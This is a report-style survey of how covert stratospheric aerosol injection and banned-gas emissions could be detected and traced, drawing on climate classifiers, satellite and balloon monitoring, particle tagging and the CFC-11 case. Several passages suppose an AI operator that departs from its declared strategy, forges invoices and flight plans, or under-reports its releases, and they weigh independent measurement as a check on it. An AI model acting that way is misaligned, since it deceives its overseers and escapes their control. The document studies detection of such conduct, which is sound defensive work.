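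Fingerprinting has worked well on a real slow change in the atmosphere, the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer, which Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues studied in 2025. Wang's summary, *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, describes how they examined the trend by month and height. They found that the decline in ozone-depleting gases was the main cause, and that natural variation alone was unlikely to explain the pattern. Solomon told MIT News that earlier evidence of recovery had been qualitative, and that this was the first study to quantify the confidence, at 95 percent. The study came 38 years after governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing exactly which cause to look for.

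### Looking for a cooling project in the climate

Nobody has carried out SAI on a scale that would affect the climate, so researchers have to use simulations to study how quickly they could detect it. In *Best Scale for Detecting the Effects of Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, Lo, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2018) used four climate models' simulations of a constant yearly injection. They treated a run from one model as if it were the real world, took the fingerprints from the others, and repeated this in 32 combinations.

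The best results came from comparing surface temperatures in three broad bands, the tropics and the regions to the north and south of them. The cooling was detectable within ten years in 27 of the 32 tests, and within five years in 14. With the global average alone, it was detectable in 24. Gaps in the existing thermometer network made little difference, but results for single continents were much worse, with between 7 and 16 detections each, because weather noise is greater over a smaller area. Even with the three bands, the cooling went undetected in five tests after the project had run at full strength for a decade. Lo and colleagues suggest that surface temperature may be the wrong thing to measure, and that temperatures at different heights, or the sunlight reflected back to space, might give a stronger signal.

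Detection also depends on the statistical method. *Detecting sulphate aerosol geoengineering with different methods*, an earlier study of the same scenario, found that the best method detected the signal within a decade in about 66 percent of tests, but that the results depended heavily on how the data were smoothed.

More recent studies use machine learning. Researchers train a classifier, a program that assigns each example to a category, on simulations with known answers, then test it on simulations it has not seen. *Identifying the regional emergence of climate patterns in the ARISE-SAI-1.5 simulations* (Labe, Barnes and Hurrell, 2023) tests whether a classifier can identify which of two simulated futures a yearly map came from. In one, SAI starts in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5°C, and in the other, warming continues without SAI. With temperature maps, the classifier could do this in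 under a decade for most regions. Rainfall was harder because it varies more from year to year. Given temperatures over all the world's land, the classifier made no mistakes after about the first five years.

In *Detecting the regional emergence of climate signals with machine learning*, Labe, Barnes and Hurrell (2022) also trained a neural network to estimate how long SAI had been going on, which would be useful to anyone who discovered a project late. The network did reasonably well with temperatures in some places, such as tropical land, and poorly with rainfall.

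*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of an AI operator that departs from its instructions. Petchetti and Visioni asked whether one could tell from the climate which of five SAI strategies was in use. The strategies inject particles at different latitudes, but all adjust the amount each year to reach the same global temperature, 1.0°C above the pre-industrial level. An operator could therefore promise one strategy, carry out another, and still reach the temperature target.

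Each strategy had three simulations covering 2035 to 2069. Petchetti and Visioni trained a classifier on two of the three and tested whether it could identify the strategies in the third from yearly averages of temperature, rainfall and polar sea ice. They repeated this until each simulation had served as the test, which gave 15 classifications for each year. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. To measure how high accuracy could get by chance, they shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times and recorded the highest yearly accuracy in each shuffle. They set a threshold that only a fifth of the shuffles reached in any year, and counted the strategies as distinguishable once the real accuracy had stayed above it for two years in a row.

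| What the classifier used | Accuracy in its best year | Distinguishable from |
|---|---|---|
| Global and regional averages of everything | 0.87 | 2043 |
| Regional averages of everything | 0.80 | 2045 |
| Global averages of everything | 0.73 | 2049 |
| Antarctic sea ice only | 0.60 | 2063 |
| Global temperature only | 0.40 | Never |

The three broadest sets of clues took 8 to 14 years, and the best of them got 13 of the 15 answers right in its best year. Global temperature did not help. Nearly half the shuffles had a year at least as good as its 0.40, so that score could easily be due to chance even though it is above the rate expected from guessing. This follows from the design, since every strategy holds global temperature at the same level. More generally, a quantity that an operator controls is a poor guide to what else the operator is doing.

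The waiting times are imprecise because they depend on a technical setting that limits how closely the classifier fits its training data. When Petchetti and Visioni varied this setting, the year of detection with the best set of clues ranged from 2039 to 2049, or 4 to 14 years after the start.

### Why the waiting times differ

Petchetti and Visioni also describe a 2026 study by Dong, Connolly and Barnes, whose classifier could tell within about two years which of seven latitudes an injection came from. Choosing among only five strategies took 8 to 14 years in Petchetti and Visioni's simulations because the strategies share a temperature target, which removes most of the difference between them. Dong and colleagues simulated actors working alone, with no common target, so the seven injections could have very different effects on the climate. Labe and colleagues' question was also easier,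 because one of their two futures keeps warming and the gap between them grows every year.

The timing of the cooling and the strictness of the test also explain some of the difference. Petchetti and Visioni's projects take ten years to reach full cooling, so the signal is weak for much of the time before the strategies become distinguishable. The researchers also applied a demanding test to only three simulations of each strategy, and they say that having so few may have delayed the point at which they could tell the strategies apart.

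A classifier trained on one project may not recognise another. Petchetti and Visioni tested their classifier on versions of one of their five strategies with more and less cooling. It recognised the strategy more confidently when there was more cooling, but the results were no longer statistically significant when there was less. A covert project or a small breach of an agreement would probably involve less cooling than the projects in these studies, so it may be harder to recognise.

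All these classifier results are probably optimistic, because Petchetti and Visioni trained and tested their classifier on simulations from a single climate model, and Labe and colleagues used the same model. If that model is wrong about how rainfall responds to particles, or how much the climate varies naturally, the classifier learns the mistake and passes a test that contains the same mistake, but would do worse on the real climate. Lo and colleagues used one model to test fingerprints from others, which is a better check for this problem, although models can share errors. The classifiers also had to pick an answer from a short list. A real investigator would have to consider whether any of the listed strategies was in use at all, and whether the greenhouse gas emissions in the simulations matched the real ones.

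### Where in the climate to look

Many of the effects people would care about most take even longer to establish. *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* compares a world cooled by SAI with one that has the same average temperature because it has less greenhouse gas. The difference in global rainfall exceeds one standard deviation of the noise after 11 years, which is a low bar because noise alone exceeds it about a third of the time. In many regions, the differences in local temperature and rainfall do not reach even this bar by the end of the century. Farmers who blamed a run of droughts on the project might be right but unable to prove it from their own weather records.

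Extreme heat and cold are an exception. *Detecting changes in global extremes under the GLENS-SAI climate* found that a classifier could detect regional changes in extreme temperatures within one year of the first aerosol injection, but needed 15 years for extreme rainfall. Ariel Morrison, in *Natural variability can mask forced permafrost response to stratospheric aerosol injection*, estimates that detecting the effect of the injections on permafrost could take 10 to 30 years.

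Global warming shows how much the choice of measurement can affect when a slow change is detected. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues asked when scientists could have detected human influence on the climate if they had had modern instruments and models. According to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, scientists could have detected it by 1885 from the cooling of the stratosphere. The warming of the troposphere, where people live, does not stand out until the second half of the twentieth century. The cause was the same in both layers, but its effect in the stratosphere looked much less like natural variation.

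Interventions generally take longest to detect in the surface climate because it responds late in the chain of cause and effect. Particles reflect sunlight, the loss of sunlight changes temperatures, and temperatures change rainfall, with delays and extra noise along the way. Measuring the added particles or gas directly avoids most of that delay and noise. By Weatherhead and colleagues' formula, a gas whose concentration rose by 5 percent a year would be detectable after about a year, given monthly noise of 1 percent and a φ of 0.5.

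## Finding added particles in the stratosphere

A direct search for added particles has a good chance of finding a project large enough to affect the climate, but very little chance of finding a small test.

### How large a project would have to be

Most SAI proposals involve sulfur dioxide, a gas that volcanoes emit. It turns into reflective sulfate droplets over a few weeks or months. *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cooling the Earth by 1°C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of the gas a year. The releases would have to continue to maintain the cooling, since the particles last only about a year.

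Using solid particles made in a factory would not make the operation much smaller. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Particles to Policy* that each watt per square metre of cooling needs about 7 million tonnes of such particles in the air. Offsetting 2.5 of the roughly 3 watts that greenhouse gases have added since 1850 would take 17 million tonnes a year, 2,000 aircraft and $100 billion a year. Even a project with less than a third of that effect would need about 500 aircraft, each lifting an average of 27 tonnes a day.

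These figures make a lone operator improbable. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes work by a Harvard researcher, who finds that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* (Physics World, 2018) describes an earlier cost study, which concluded that a large aircraft programme would be unlikely to stay secret.

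Make Sunsets, a US start-up that releases sulfur dioxide from balloons, works on a far smaller scale than 8 million tonnes. Balloon tests of this general kind involve anything from a few kilograms to some tens of tonnes of gas. According to SimpliFlying's *The high-stakes gamble of solar radiation management*, a consultancy newsletter, the company first launched in Mexico, moved back to the United States after a controversy there, and later came under investigation by the US Environmental Protection Agency. People know about its releases because the company announced them.

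### What satellites can detect

Several kinds of satellite instrument can detect particles in the stratosphere, and each has a different weakness. Solar occultation instruments measure how much the edge of the atmosphere dims the Sun at sunrise and sunset. They are very sensitive, but SAGE III, the one on the International Space Station, gets only about 30 views a day. Limb scattering instruments measure sunlight that the edge of the atmosphere scatters towards them, but their results are noisier. Lidars fire a laser downwards and can detect thin layers, but only along a narrow track, and they cannot identify what the layers are made of. Downward-pointing infrared instruments can identify sulfate and sulfur dioxide, but they give little information about height.

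Lange and colleagues tested the occultation method with simulations. They modelled continuous releases equivalent to 2 and 4 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, calculated what an instrument like SAGE III would record, and inferred the particles from those readings. They allowed for errors in the instrument's pointing and in the assumed temperature, pressure and ozone. They counted a layer as detected if it exceeded the measurement error and lay more than two standard deviations from the natural average.

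Both releases passed once the layer had reached its full thickness, which took about two years. The smaller release did not pass in its first month, when much of the gas would not yet have turned into particles. The table puts these results beside some other amounts:

| Sulfur dioxide | Example | Can satellites detect the particle layer? |
|---|---|---|
| A few kilograms to tens of tonnes | Small balloon tests | No |
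| About 170,000 tonnes | First month of a project releasing 2 million tonnes a year | Probably not, in simulations |
| About 1 million tonnes at once | Hunga eruption, 2022 | Yes |
| 2 million tonnes a year | The same project at full thickness | Yes, in simulations |
| 15–20 million tonnes at once | Pinatubo eruption, 1991 | Yes |

The detection limit for a steady release could be well below 2 million tonnes a year, because Lange and colleagues did not test smaller releases or look at the months between the first and the last. At 2 million tonnes a year, the layer's forcing is about 0.3 watts per square metre, a tenth of what greenhouse gases have added. Satellites should therefore detect this kind of intervention before it affects the climate much.

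That conclusion depends on what counts as natural variation. Lange and colleagues based their estimate on 2002 to 2004, when the stratosphere was unusually clear. *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere* (2026), by Lange and a partly different team, found that 5 million tonnes a year of solid particles would also be detectable. A referee asked why they had again used only quiet conditions, when eruptions and increasingly frequent forest fires have made particle levels highly variable over the past two decades. This is a fair objection to both studies, but the fully formed layer in the 2025 study was on the order of ten times as thick as the threshold for natural variation, so it would probably be detectable against a more variable background too.

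Detecting much smaller releases would require a new kind of satellite. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, studied CAIRT, a proposed instrument that would measure the infrared glow of the atmosphere's edge to identify both the gas and the particles and find their height. They simulated the first weeks of an SAI programme, when it had released less than 200 tonnes in total. On a single pass, CAIRT would have measured 3.1 tonnes of sulfur dioxide at one place, compared with 3.4 tonnes in the simulation, and 0.4 tonnes at another, compared with 0.5.

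Sellitto and colleagues conclude that such an instrument could find a release of a few tonnes within hours or days. The amount is better supported than the speed, because they tested the simulated instrument on monthly averages rather than on a plume that changed from day to day. Nobody is building CAIRT, which the European Space Agency considered as one of four candidate missions and did not select. Sellitto and colleagues write that satellites cannot currently detect weak early SAI quickly.

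Wake Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) sound much more confident in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, mainly because they consider bigger projects. They accept that someone could easily hide a small experiment, but argue that other countries would discover any programme big enough to change their climate long before it did so. Satellites that already monitor sulfur from individual sources on the ground could detect the fresh plumes of gas, and people could spot the aircraft. Looking for fresh gas has an advantage over looking for the finished layer because the gas is most concentrated just after release.

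Coverage is about to get worse. The space lidar CALIPSO has already stopped working, and Sellitto and colleagues expect several missions that observe the middle atmosphere to end in the next few years, leading to what other researchers have called a "data desert". Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring*, part of a plan for SAI research, warns that several important systems will reach the end of their lives before their replacements are ready. According to Reflective's *Satellite Observational Infrastructure*, a new satellite takes more than five years to begin operating after its first large-scale funding, although one mature design could be operating within three and a half. A satellite funded in early 2027 would therefore start providing measurements in the second half of 2030 at the earliest, and more typically in 2032 or later.

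### Balloons and research aircraft

Balloons can detect smaller changes than most satellites because they carry instruments into the stratosphere. NOAA's Balloon Baseline Stratospheric Aerosol Profiles network uses weather balloons that rise to about 30 kilometres with a payload of less than 2.7 kilograms. A small pump draws air past a laser, and each particle scatters a flash of light whose brightness indicates the particle's size. The instrument counts particles as small as 140 nanometres across, less than a five-hundredth of the width of a human hair.

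*Global and systematic stratospheric aerosol number and size distributions* (Kate Smith, Baron and colleagues, 2026) lists ten places where the balloons have flown, from Alaska to the South Pole. Eight are regular sites. Boulder, Colorado, launches a balloon every two or three weeks, and the others aim for one every three months. A single site can represent a whole band of latitude because winds spread particles around the globe much faster than they carry them north or south. A flight every three months would miss a plume in its first days, but it could still find a layer that someone kept replenishing.

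The network's main job is to establish what is normal. NOAA's Troy Thornberry said in a New York Times report that the agency wanted regular launches from seven sites for three to five years, after which it should be able to identify unusual increases with confidence (Flavelle 2024, *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering*). The network now has more than seven sites, but its two tropical ones, in Suriname and Palau, only began regular flights around 2025. By Thornberry's estimate, their baselines will not be ready until about 2028 to 2030. The tropics matter especially because air rises into the stratosphere there and then spreads towards the poles.

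In 2024 the project cost less than $1 million a year. Each instrument package cost about $15,000, and most were recovered and flown again. Kate Smith and colleagues described the launches as ongoing in August 2026, after the US budget decisions of 2025 and 2026. But the network depends on the goodwill of NOAA's partners abroad, who launch balloons without payment, as well as on American funding.

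If a balloon found something suspicious, NOAA would want to send an aircraft. NOAA's *A major airborne research mission of the stratosphere is underway in Alaska* describes the SABRE mission, which began in 2023 with a converted Cold War bomber, the WB-57, carrying 17 instruments. NOAA planned further flights over the tropics in 2024 and the Southern Hemisphere in 2025. NOAA also has an instrument that can measure sulfur dioxide at one part per trillion. Because the gas disappears as the particles form, measuring it would help establish whether a layer was new.

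Thornberry estimated that his team could fly this instrument within three weeks of detecting a plume, for $1 million to $1.5 million in flight time. But few aircraft can make such flights, and research planes reach only about 21 kilometres, so they can sample the lower part of the layer, while balloons can sample higher up. A WB-57 would be most useful for confirming and explaining a detection already made by another instrument.

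### Eruptions, smoke and false alarms

An unusual layer of particles is far more likely to come from a volcano or a fire than from a secret project. John Fasullo, a scientist at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, told Scientific American (*Old Bomber Plane Will Sniff the Sky for Geoengineering Particles*) that major eruptions happen about once every 30 years and major wildfires every couple of years. Particles from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 lingered for up to eight months. Moderate eruptions also reach the stratosphere, and Kate Smith and colleagues note that these disturbances make it hard to find a quiet period to use as a baseline.

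Investigators would have four main ways to tell a deliberate release from a natural event:

- **Chemistry.** Infrared measurements or direct samples can distinguish sulfate from smoke, and would show if the particles were manufactured solids. They help much less with a volcano, because its sulfur dioxide turns into the same sulfate as anyone else's.
- **Altitude.** Larger eruptions generally send their gas higher. A small amount of gas at a great height would therefore look odd.
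- **Location.** A plume can be compared with the known positions of volcanoes and large fires. An eruption strong enough to reach the stratosphere is hard to miss from the ground or from space.
- **Timing.** An eruption adds most of its gas in a burst, and a climate project has to keep adding more.

Timing is an especially useful clue. If particles have a lifetime of one year, the layer from a single eruption shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after one year and 14 percent after two. The layer from a steady project grows, reaching 63 percent of its full thickness after one year and 86 percent after two. Investigators could see the difference within months if nothing else disturbed the stratosphere. A second eruption or a large fire would obscure this difference, and investigators would have to rely more on the other three clues.

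Scientists have already disagreed about the cause of a small, gradual increase in stratospheric particles. Kate Smith and colleagues recount that one group found no significant trend in background particles between 1970 and 2004. Another group found an increase after 2002 and attributed it to sulfur pollution that the Asian monsoon had carried upwards. Others argued that moderate volcanic eruptions were the likely cause. Nobody suspected a secret project, but the dispute shows how long such an increase can remain unexplained even after instruments have detected it.

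The Hunga eruption was a more encouraging test. NOAA's team launched balloons 7 and 10 days after it and found that particles were forming unexpectedly fast. However, the team already knew when and where Hunga had erupted, so it did not have to find the plume first.

Researchers could prepare better for an event without such an obvious starting point. Reflective proposes modelling the particle sizes and patterns that different releases would produce, so that investigators could compare them with their observations. Its *SAI Research Roadmap* estimates that the modelling would take 12 to 18 months. Until someone does it, an investigation will depend heavily on experts' judgement of what looks natural.

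### Following particles back to their source

A fresh plume contains information about where it was released, but wind soon destroys most of that information. Yahav and colleagues use a typical east–west wind speed of 10 metres per second for the lower stratosphere, which would carry particles about 18,000 kilometres in three weeks, almost halfway around the equator. Wind speeds also vary with height and place, so the plume stretches and mixes, spreading around its whole band of latitude within weeks to a few months. North–south mixing is slower, at roughly 1,000 kilometres in a month. A late sample may therefore still indicate the latitude of a release after the longitude, and therefore the country, can no longer be recovered.

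Because of this, the three weeks that NOAA would need to get an aircraft into the air is a rather long time, especially since those weeks begin only when someone notices the plume. In the meantime, balloon measurements could help by showing where the plume begins and ends at each height. Scientists can run wind models backwards from those edges to estimate its path.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has built an algorithm that, according to Flavelle, uses an observed plume to estimate how much material was released, and perhaps where and when. The team developed and tested it on data from the Pinatubo eruption, a single enormous release whose location and date were known. A much smaller release, or one that continued from several places, would be harder to analyze.

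A project that lasted for years would at least give investigators more than one chance to find a fresh plume. Even if the first hundred had mixed beyond recognition, scientists could look for the next one. A single release would give them only one chance, but its effect on the climate would soon fade.

Evidence from the ground would narrow the search further. Hundreds of large aircraft need runways, fuel, maintenance and crews, and most planes broadcast their identity and position to receivers on the ground and in orbit. An operator could switch off those transmitters, as some ships do to evade sanctions, but people could still see the aircraft and their bases. Supply records might be just as useful, since someone has to produce and transport millions of tonnes of material. Reflective lists an analysis of the sulfur supply chain as unfinished work and expects it to take three to six months.

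An AI-directed actor would have the same physical needs. An AI system might forge a company's invoices or flight plans, but it would also have to make the records of suppliers, ports, airfields and tax offices match, and hide the aircraft from observers on the ground. A project at this scale would be much harder to keep secret than one that existed mostly on computers.

### Tagging particles at the factory

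If several countries ran an approved project together, their particles would mix, making it hard to tell whether one country had released more than its share. Yahav and colleagues propose marking the particles before release and monitoring how much the whole layer cools the Earth. Three of the four authors work at Stardust Labs, which is developing solid particles for SAI. The fourth, the Columbia University law professor Matthew Waxman, declares that he consults for the company. Stardust therefore has a commercial interest in rules that require traceable particles, although the authors say deploying SAI now would be premature. The four made their case again in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published in Lawfare in December 2026.

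Each particle would carry a batch code and a factory signature. The batch code would be made from harmless trace elements or isotopes in chosen amounts, and anyone with the right equipment could match it to a public register. The factory signature would come from the factory's materials and processes or from secret markers, and only the coordinating authority and approved laboratories would know it. They would still catch someone who copied a public code if the factory signature was wrong.

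Twenty markers, each present at one of ten levels, would allow 10²⁰ codes. If the project assigned codes at random to 100 million batches, the chance that any two would share a code would be about 1 in 20,000. Reading the codes could be harder than creating enough of them, because a sample from a mixed layer contains particles from many batches. A laboratory would have to read each particle separately, and a particle half a micrometre across weighs less than a trillionth of a gram. Yahav and colleagues want small trials to establish whether the tags survive in the stratosphere and can be traced to the right operator.

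The other half of the proposal is to set a limit on the layer's radiative forcing and check it independently. Satellites can already measure the total energy entering and leaving the Earth, but clouds and other influences make that total vary widely. Yahav and colleagues put the threshold for detecting a layer this way at 0.7 watts per square metre or more, which by their figures is the effect of a 5-million-tonne layer. They propose measuring the particles' amount, size, height and latitude instead, and calculating the forcing from those. An occultation instrument can make its share of these measurements to within about 5 percent and would cost $150 million to $300 million, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion for a system that measures the total energy.

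This would be a valuable check on an AI system that ran an approved project, because it would not rely on the system's own reports. If the AI released 20 percent more than it declared, the excess would probably show up in the measured layer, but an excess of 2 or 3 percent might not. If an excess were found, tags could help identify the batches and the factory involved, but not who ordered the extra flights.

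Yahav and colleagues say that both parts of their plan depend on manufactured particles. This is true of tagging, because sulfate forms in the air after the gas has left the aircraft. It is less true of calculating forcing. Sulfate particles change size, which makes the calculation more uncertain, but simulations by Lange and colleagues indicate that existing instruments could measure a sulfate layer too. Governments could therefore adopt the monitoring without buying anything from Stardust.

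The plan is weakest against an outsider who never agreed to it. In one passage, Yahav and colleagues write that sampling combined with measurements of forcing could identify the responsible party even if it was outside the coalition. Later they concede that, for small-scale covert activity, untagged material would narrow the list of possible sources but would not by itself identify the actor. The later statement is the correct one, because a missing tag can rule out the registered factories if their records and security are good, but it cannot show which unregistered factory made the material.

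A missing tag would not be enough even to infer that someone was adding particles without declaring it, because volcanoes, fires and ordinary pollution already put untagged particles into the stratosphere. Investigators would first have to rule out these sources. That would be fairly easy for manufactured solids, but for sulfate they would again have to rely on the height, location and timing of the particles. They would still need to find a fresh plume, an aircraft or a supplier to learn who was responsible.

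## Finding a banned gas and tracing it to a region

Investigators have more time to find a long-lived gas than a plume of particles, because the gas can still be detected years after its release. The best real test of whether they can find and locate a hidden, slow release came when somebody started making CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foam-blowing gas, again in the early 2010s.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The only large source left should have been the "bank", the gas made before the ban that still leaks from old foam, cooling equipment and landfills. The bank shrinks as it leaks, so emissions should have fallen every year. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, describes how emissions departed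 from this expected decline.

Emissions began to rise in 2013. A team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported the rise publicly in 2018. In 2019 a second team traced much of it to eastern China, and during that same year emissions fell back to their earlier level. The public alarm therefore came about five years after the release began, and the region took another year. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021 issue* (2021) gives the amounts:

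| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Each ± is one standard deviation. The global totals are uncertain by 10,000 tonnes, but the rise between the first two periods is less uncertain, at 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes before rounding. Much of the uncertainty in the totals comes from the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11, for which the best estimate is 52 years but which could be from 43 to 67. A wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for all years in the same direction, so it has little effect on the difference between them.

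### Half a part per trillion a year

The extra emissions were tiny compared with the CFC-11 already in the air. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so one part per trillion of any gas is 1.8 × 10⁸ moles. For CFC-11, which weighs 137 grams per mole, that is about 25,000 tonnes. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year therefore adds about 0.5 parts per trillion a year, or 0.2 percent of the existing concentration of about 230 parts per trillion.

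A single reading could not reveal an effect this small, because an AGAGE instrument's repeated readings of the same sample typically differ by more than the effect of a whole year. But averaging many readings greatly reduces this variation, and the effect adds up from year to year. NOAA runs a separate global network with its own instruments. Data from one network gave a rise of 11,000 tonnes a year and data from the other gave 17,000, so a fault in one set of instruments could not explain the rise.

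The concentration of CFC-11 kept falling, but the decline slowed from 2.0 parts per trillion (0.8 percent) a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.1 parts per trillion (0.5 percent) a year between 2014 and 2018. The extra emissions account for only 0.5 of the 0.9 parts per trillion a year by which the decline slowed.

Most of the rest of the slowing would have happened anyway. The air loses about one fifty-second of its CFC-11 each year, so the yearly loss shrinks as the concentration falls. Between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, the concentration dropped by about 15 parts per trillion, which cut the yearly loss by about 0.3 parts per trillion. Adding that to the 0.5 gives 0.8, and the remaining 0.1 is well within the errors. Because the decline would have slowed even if nobody had broken the ban, scientists could detect a breach only by calculating how much slowing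 to expect and finding that the actual slowing was greater.

### Emissions or the circulation of the air?

The balance is less reliable over short periods. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and air moves between the stratosphere and the troposphere faster in some years than in others. When less of the depleted air comes down, the concentration at the ground is higher than expected even without extra emissions.

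The quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular swing in the winds of the tropical stratosphere, can shift the emissions estimate for a single year by about 6,000 tonnes on average and sometimes by 10,000, which is nearly as large as the rise the scientists were trying to establish. Averaging over three to five years removes most of the error, because the oscillation raises the estimate in some years and lowers it in others.

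Uncertainty about the effect of atmospheric circulation accounts for much of the delay. NOAA scientists were already asking at conferences in 2016 whether emissions or the circulation explained the slowdown. In a 2018 paper, they compared the average for 2014 to 2016 with the decade before, and still allowed that the circulation might account for as much as 40 to 60 percent of the apparent rise in emissions. Researchers later corrected for the circulation using three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and again found a rise of 13,000 tonnes, which makes such a large contribution from the circulation unlikely.

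Two other clues pointed to human emissions, and one also gave a rough location. CFC-11 is slightly more concentrated in the northern hemisphere, where people emit most of it, than in the southern. The difference grew from 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 to 2.9 in 2014–2017, then shrank to 2.1 in 2019, which suggests a northern source that started and stopped. The second clue is that scientists found no CFC-11 in air extracted from compacted snow that fell before anyone made the gas. This rules out volcanoes and other natural sources, which are harder to rule out for sulfate in the stratosphere.

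### Working back from a spike

The first hint of a more exact location came from air samples taken in Hawaii. Samples with extra CFC-11 increasingly contained extra amounts of other industrial gases too, and wind records suggested that this air had come from East Asia. Hawaii is too far from East Asia for measurements there to be used to determine how much CFC-11 the region was emitting, or from which part.

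Two stations much closer to the source could trace the gas to a region: Gosan, on Jeju Island in South Korea, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. At Gosan, the spikes in CFC-11 that arrived with polluted air stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012 and then grew. Some spikes in 2013–2017 reached 50 to 70 parts per trillion, more than a hundred times what the extra emissions added to the global average in a year.

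Inverse modelling turns the spikes into a map of emissions. A computer model uses weather data to work out where the air in each sample had been over the previous days. From this it calculates the sample's "footprint", which is how much one tonne of emissions from each square of the map would have raised the reading. Every reading then gives an equation:

reading = baseline + h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + error

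Here x₁ is the unknown emission rate from the first square and h₁ is the footprint for that square, and so on for the others. One equation with hundreds of unknowns can't determine how much each square emits. Suppose a reading is 20 parts per trillion above the baseline, and each 1,000 tonnes a year would add 2 parts per trillion if it came from a nearby square and 0.1 if it came from a distant one. Then either 10,000 tonnes a year from the nearby square or 200,000 from the distant one would explain the reading. A reading from another day, when the wind crosses only one of the two squares, helps to decide between them. Gosan takes a reading roughly every two hours, so several years of data cover many wind directions.

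There still isn't enough information to determine the emissions from every square, so the modellers start with a first guess, which might be based on industrial statistics or spread emissions evenly over the land. A Bayesian method then adjusts the guess to fit the readings well, without moving further from it than the stated uncertainties justify. In squares that the wind rarely connects to the station, the readings have little influence and the estimate stays close to the first guess. The scientists therefore reported results only for areas to which the stations were sensitive, usually those within about 1,000 kilometres. In China this meant an eastern area with about 35 percent of the country's population.

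The largest source of error is the transport model, which simulates how wind carries the gas. Nobody can measure that error well, so four research groups analysed the data independently, using two different transport models. All four found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen. The average increase was 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes, roughly a doubling, with the largest increase in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They found no significant increase in western Japan or on the Korean Peninsula.

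Another team checked the result with air samples from Taiwan and a different method. They measured the ratio of CFC-11 to a gas with better-known emissions in polluted air, then multiplied that ratio by the other gas's emissions. Their estimate for a slightly different period was 7,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. This agrees well with the first result, but the uncertainties are so wide that disagreement was unlikely.

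### How much of the rise came from eastern China

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that eastern China accounts for 60 ± 40 percent of the global rise. The range is wide because the estimate divides a regional rise of 7,000 tonnes, with an error of more than half, by a global rise of 13,000 tonnes, with an error of about half. Dividing the rounded figures gives 54 percent, and combining the two relative errors in the usual way gives ± 42, close to the published result. Eastern China may have been responsible for anywhere from a fifth of the rise to all of it, and these are only one-standard-deviation limits.

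The scientists looked for the rest elsewhere. Emissions in the United States were falling, those in north-western Europe seemed to be falling too, and Australia's were small and steady. Flights over northern India in 2016 led to an estimate of about 1,700 tonnes a year for the country, too little for India to be a main cause. Chipperfield and colleagues conclude that emissions probably also rose in places the network cannot observe, and NOAA also reports that no one has been able to identify the remaining sources because of gaps in observation. This is a reasonable best guess, but it is still possible that there was no other source and that the two estimates differ only because of their errors.

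### New production or old foam?

Even a perfect map of emissions would not have shown that anyone had broken the treaty, because the treaty controls the production and use of CFC-11 but not its release. Demolishing old buildings could in principle have released the same gas from legally made foam.

Leakage from China's existing bank is very unlikely to explain these emissions. One estimate put the entire bank at 54,000 tonnes in 2013, but eastern China alone emitted about 56,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2017. Even if the bank was much larger than estimated, its leakage rate would have had to rise about tenfold in five years.

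Emissions of two related chemicals also fit a few years of secret production. Factories usually make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, a process that usually also yields some CFC-12. Carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,900 in 2014–2017, then returned to about 6,200. CFC-12 emissions should have been declining but stayed level until 2016, then dropped to almost nothing. Neither pattern is conclusive, since carbon tetrachloride has many industrial sources.

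Official records showed no production after 2010, so technical experts who advise the treaty's members used records of past sales and uses to estimate what the bank should be emitting. They calculated that it would take 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year to explain the rise, and thought the most likely use was insulating foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, supported this in 2018 when it reported that foam manufacturers in China had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. The investigators would have had little reason to ask without the air samples, though the samples alone could not have shown that these manufacturers were using the gas.

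### What the delay cost

The damage to the ozone layer was modest. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 totaled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes and will delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how much gas would have been emitted anyway. The excess is near the low end if old foam kept leaking almost as fast as before 2012, and near the high end if the leaks slowed as quickly as the inventory of past uses suggests.

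Every further million tonnes would delay global recovery by about 3 years and Antarctic recovery by 4 to 7. At an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, emitting a million tonnes would take 77 years, so even five years late, people caught the problem early relative to how slowly the harm was building.

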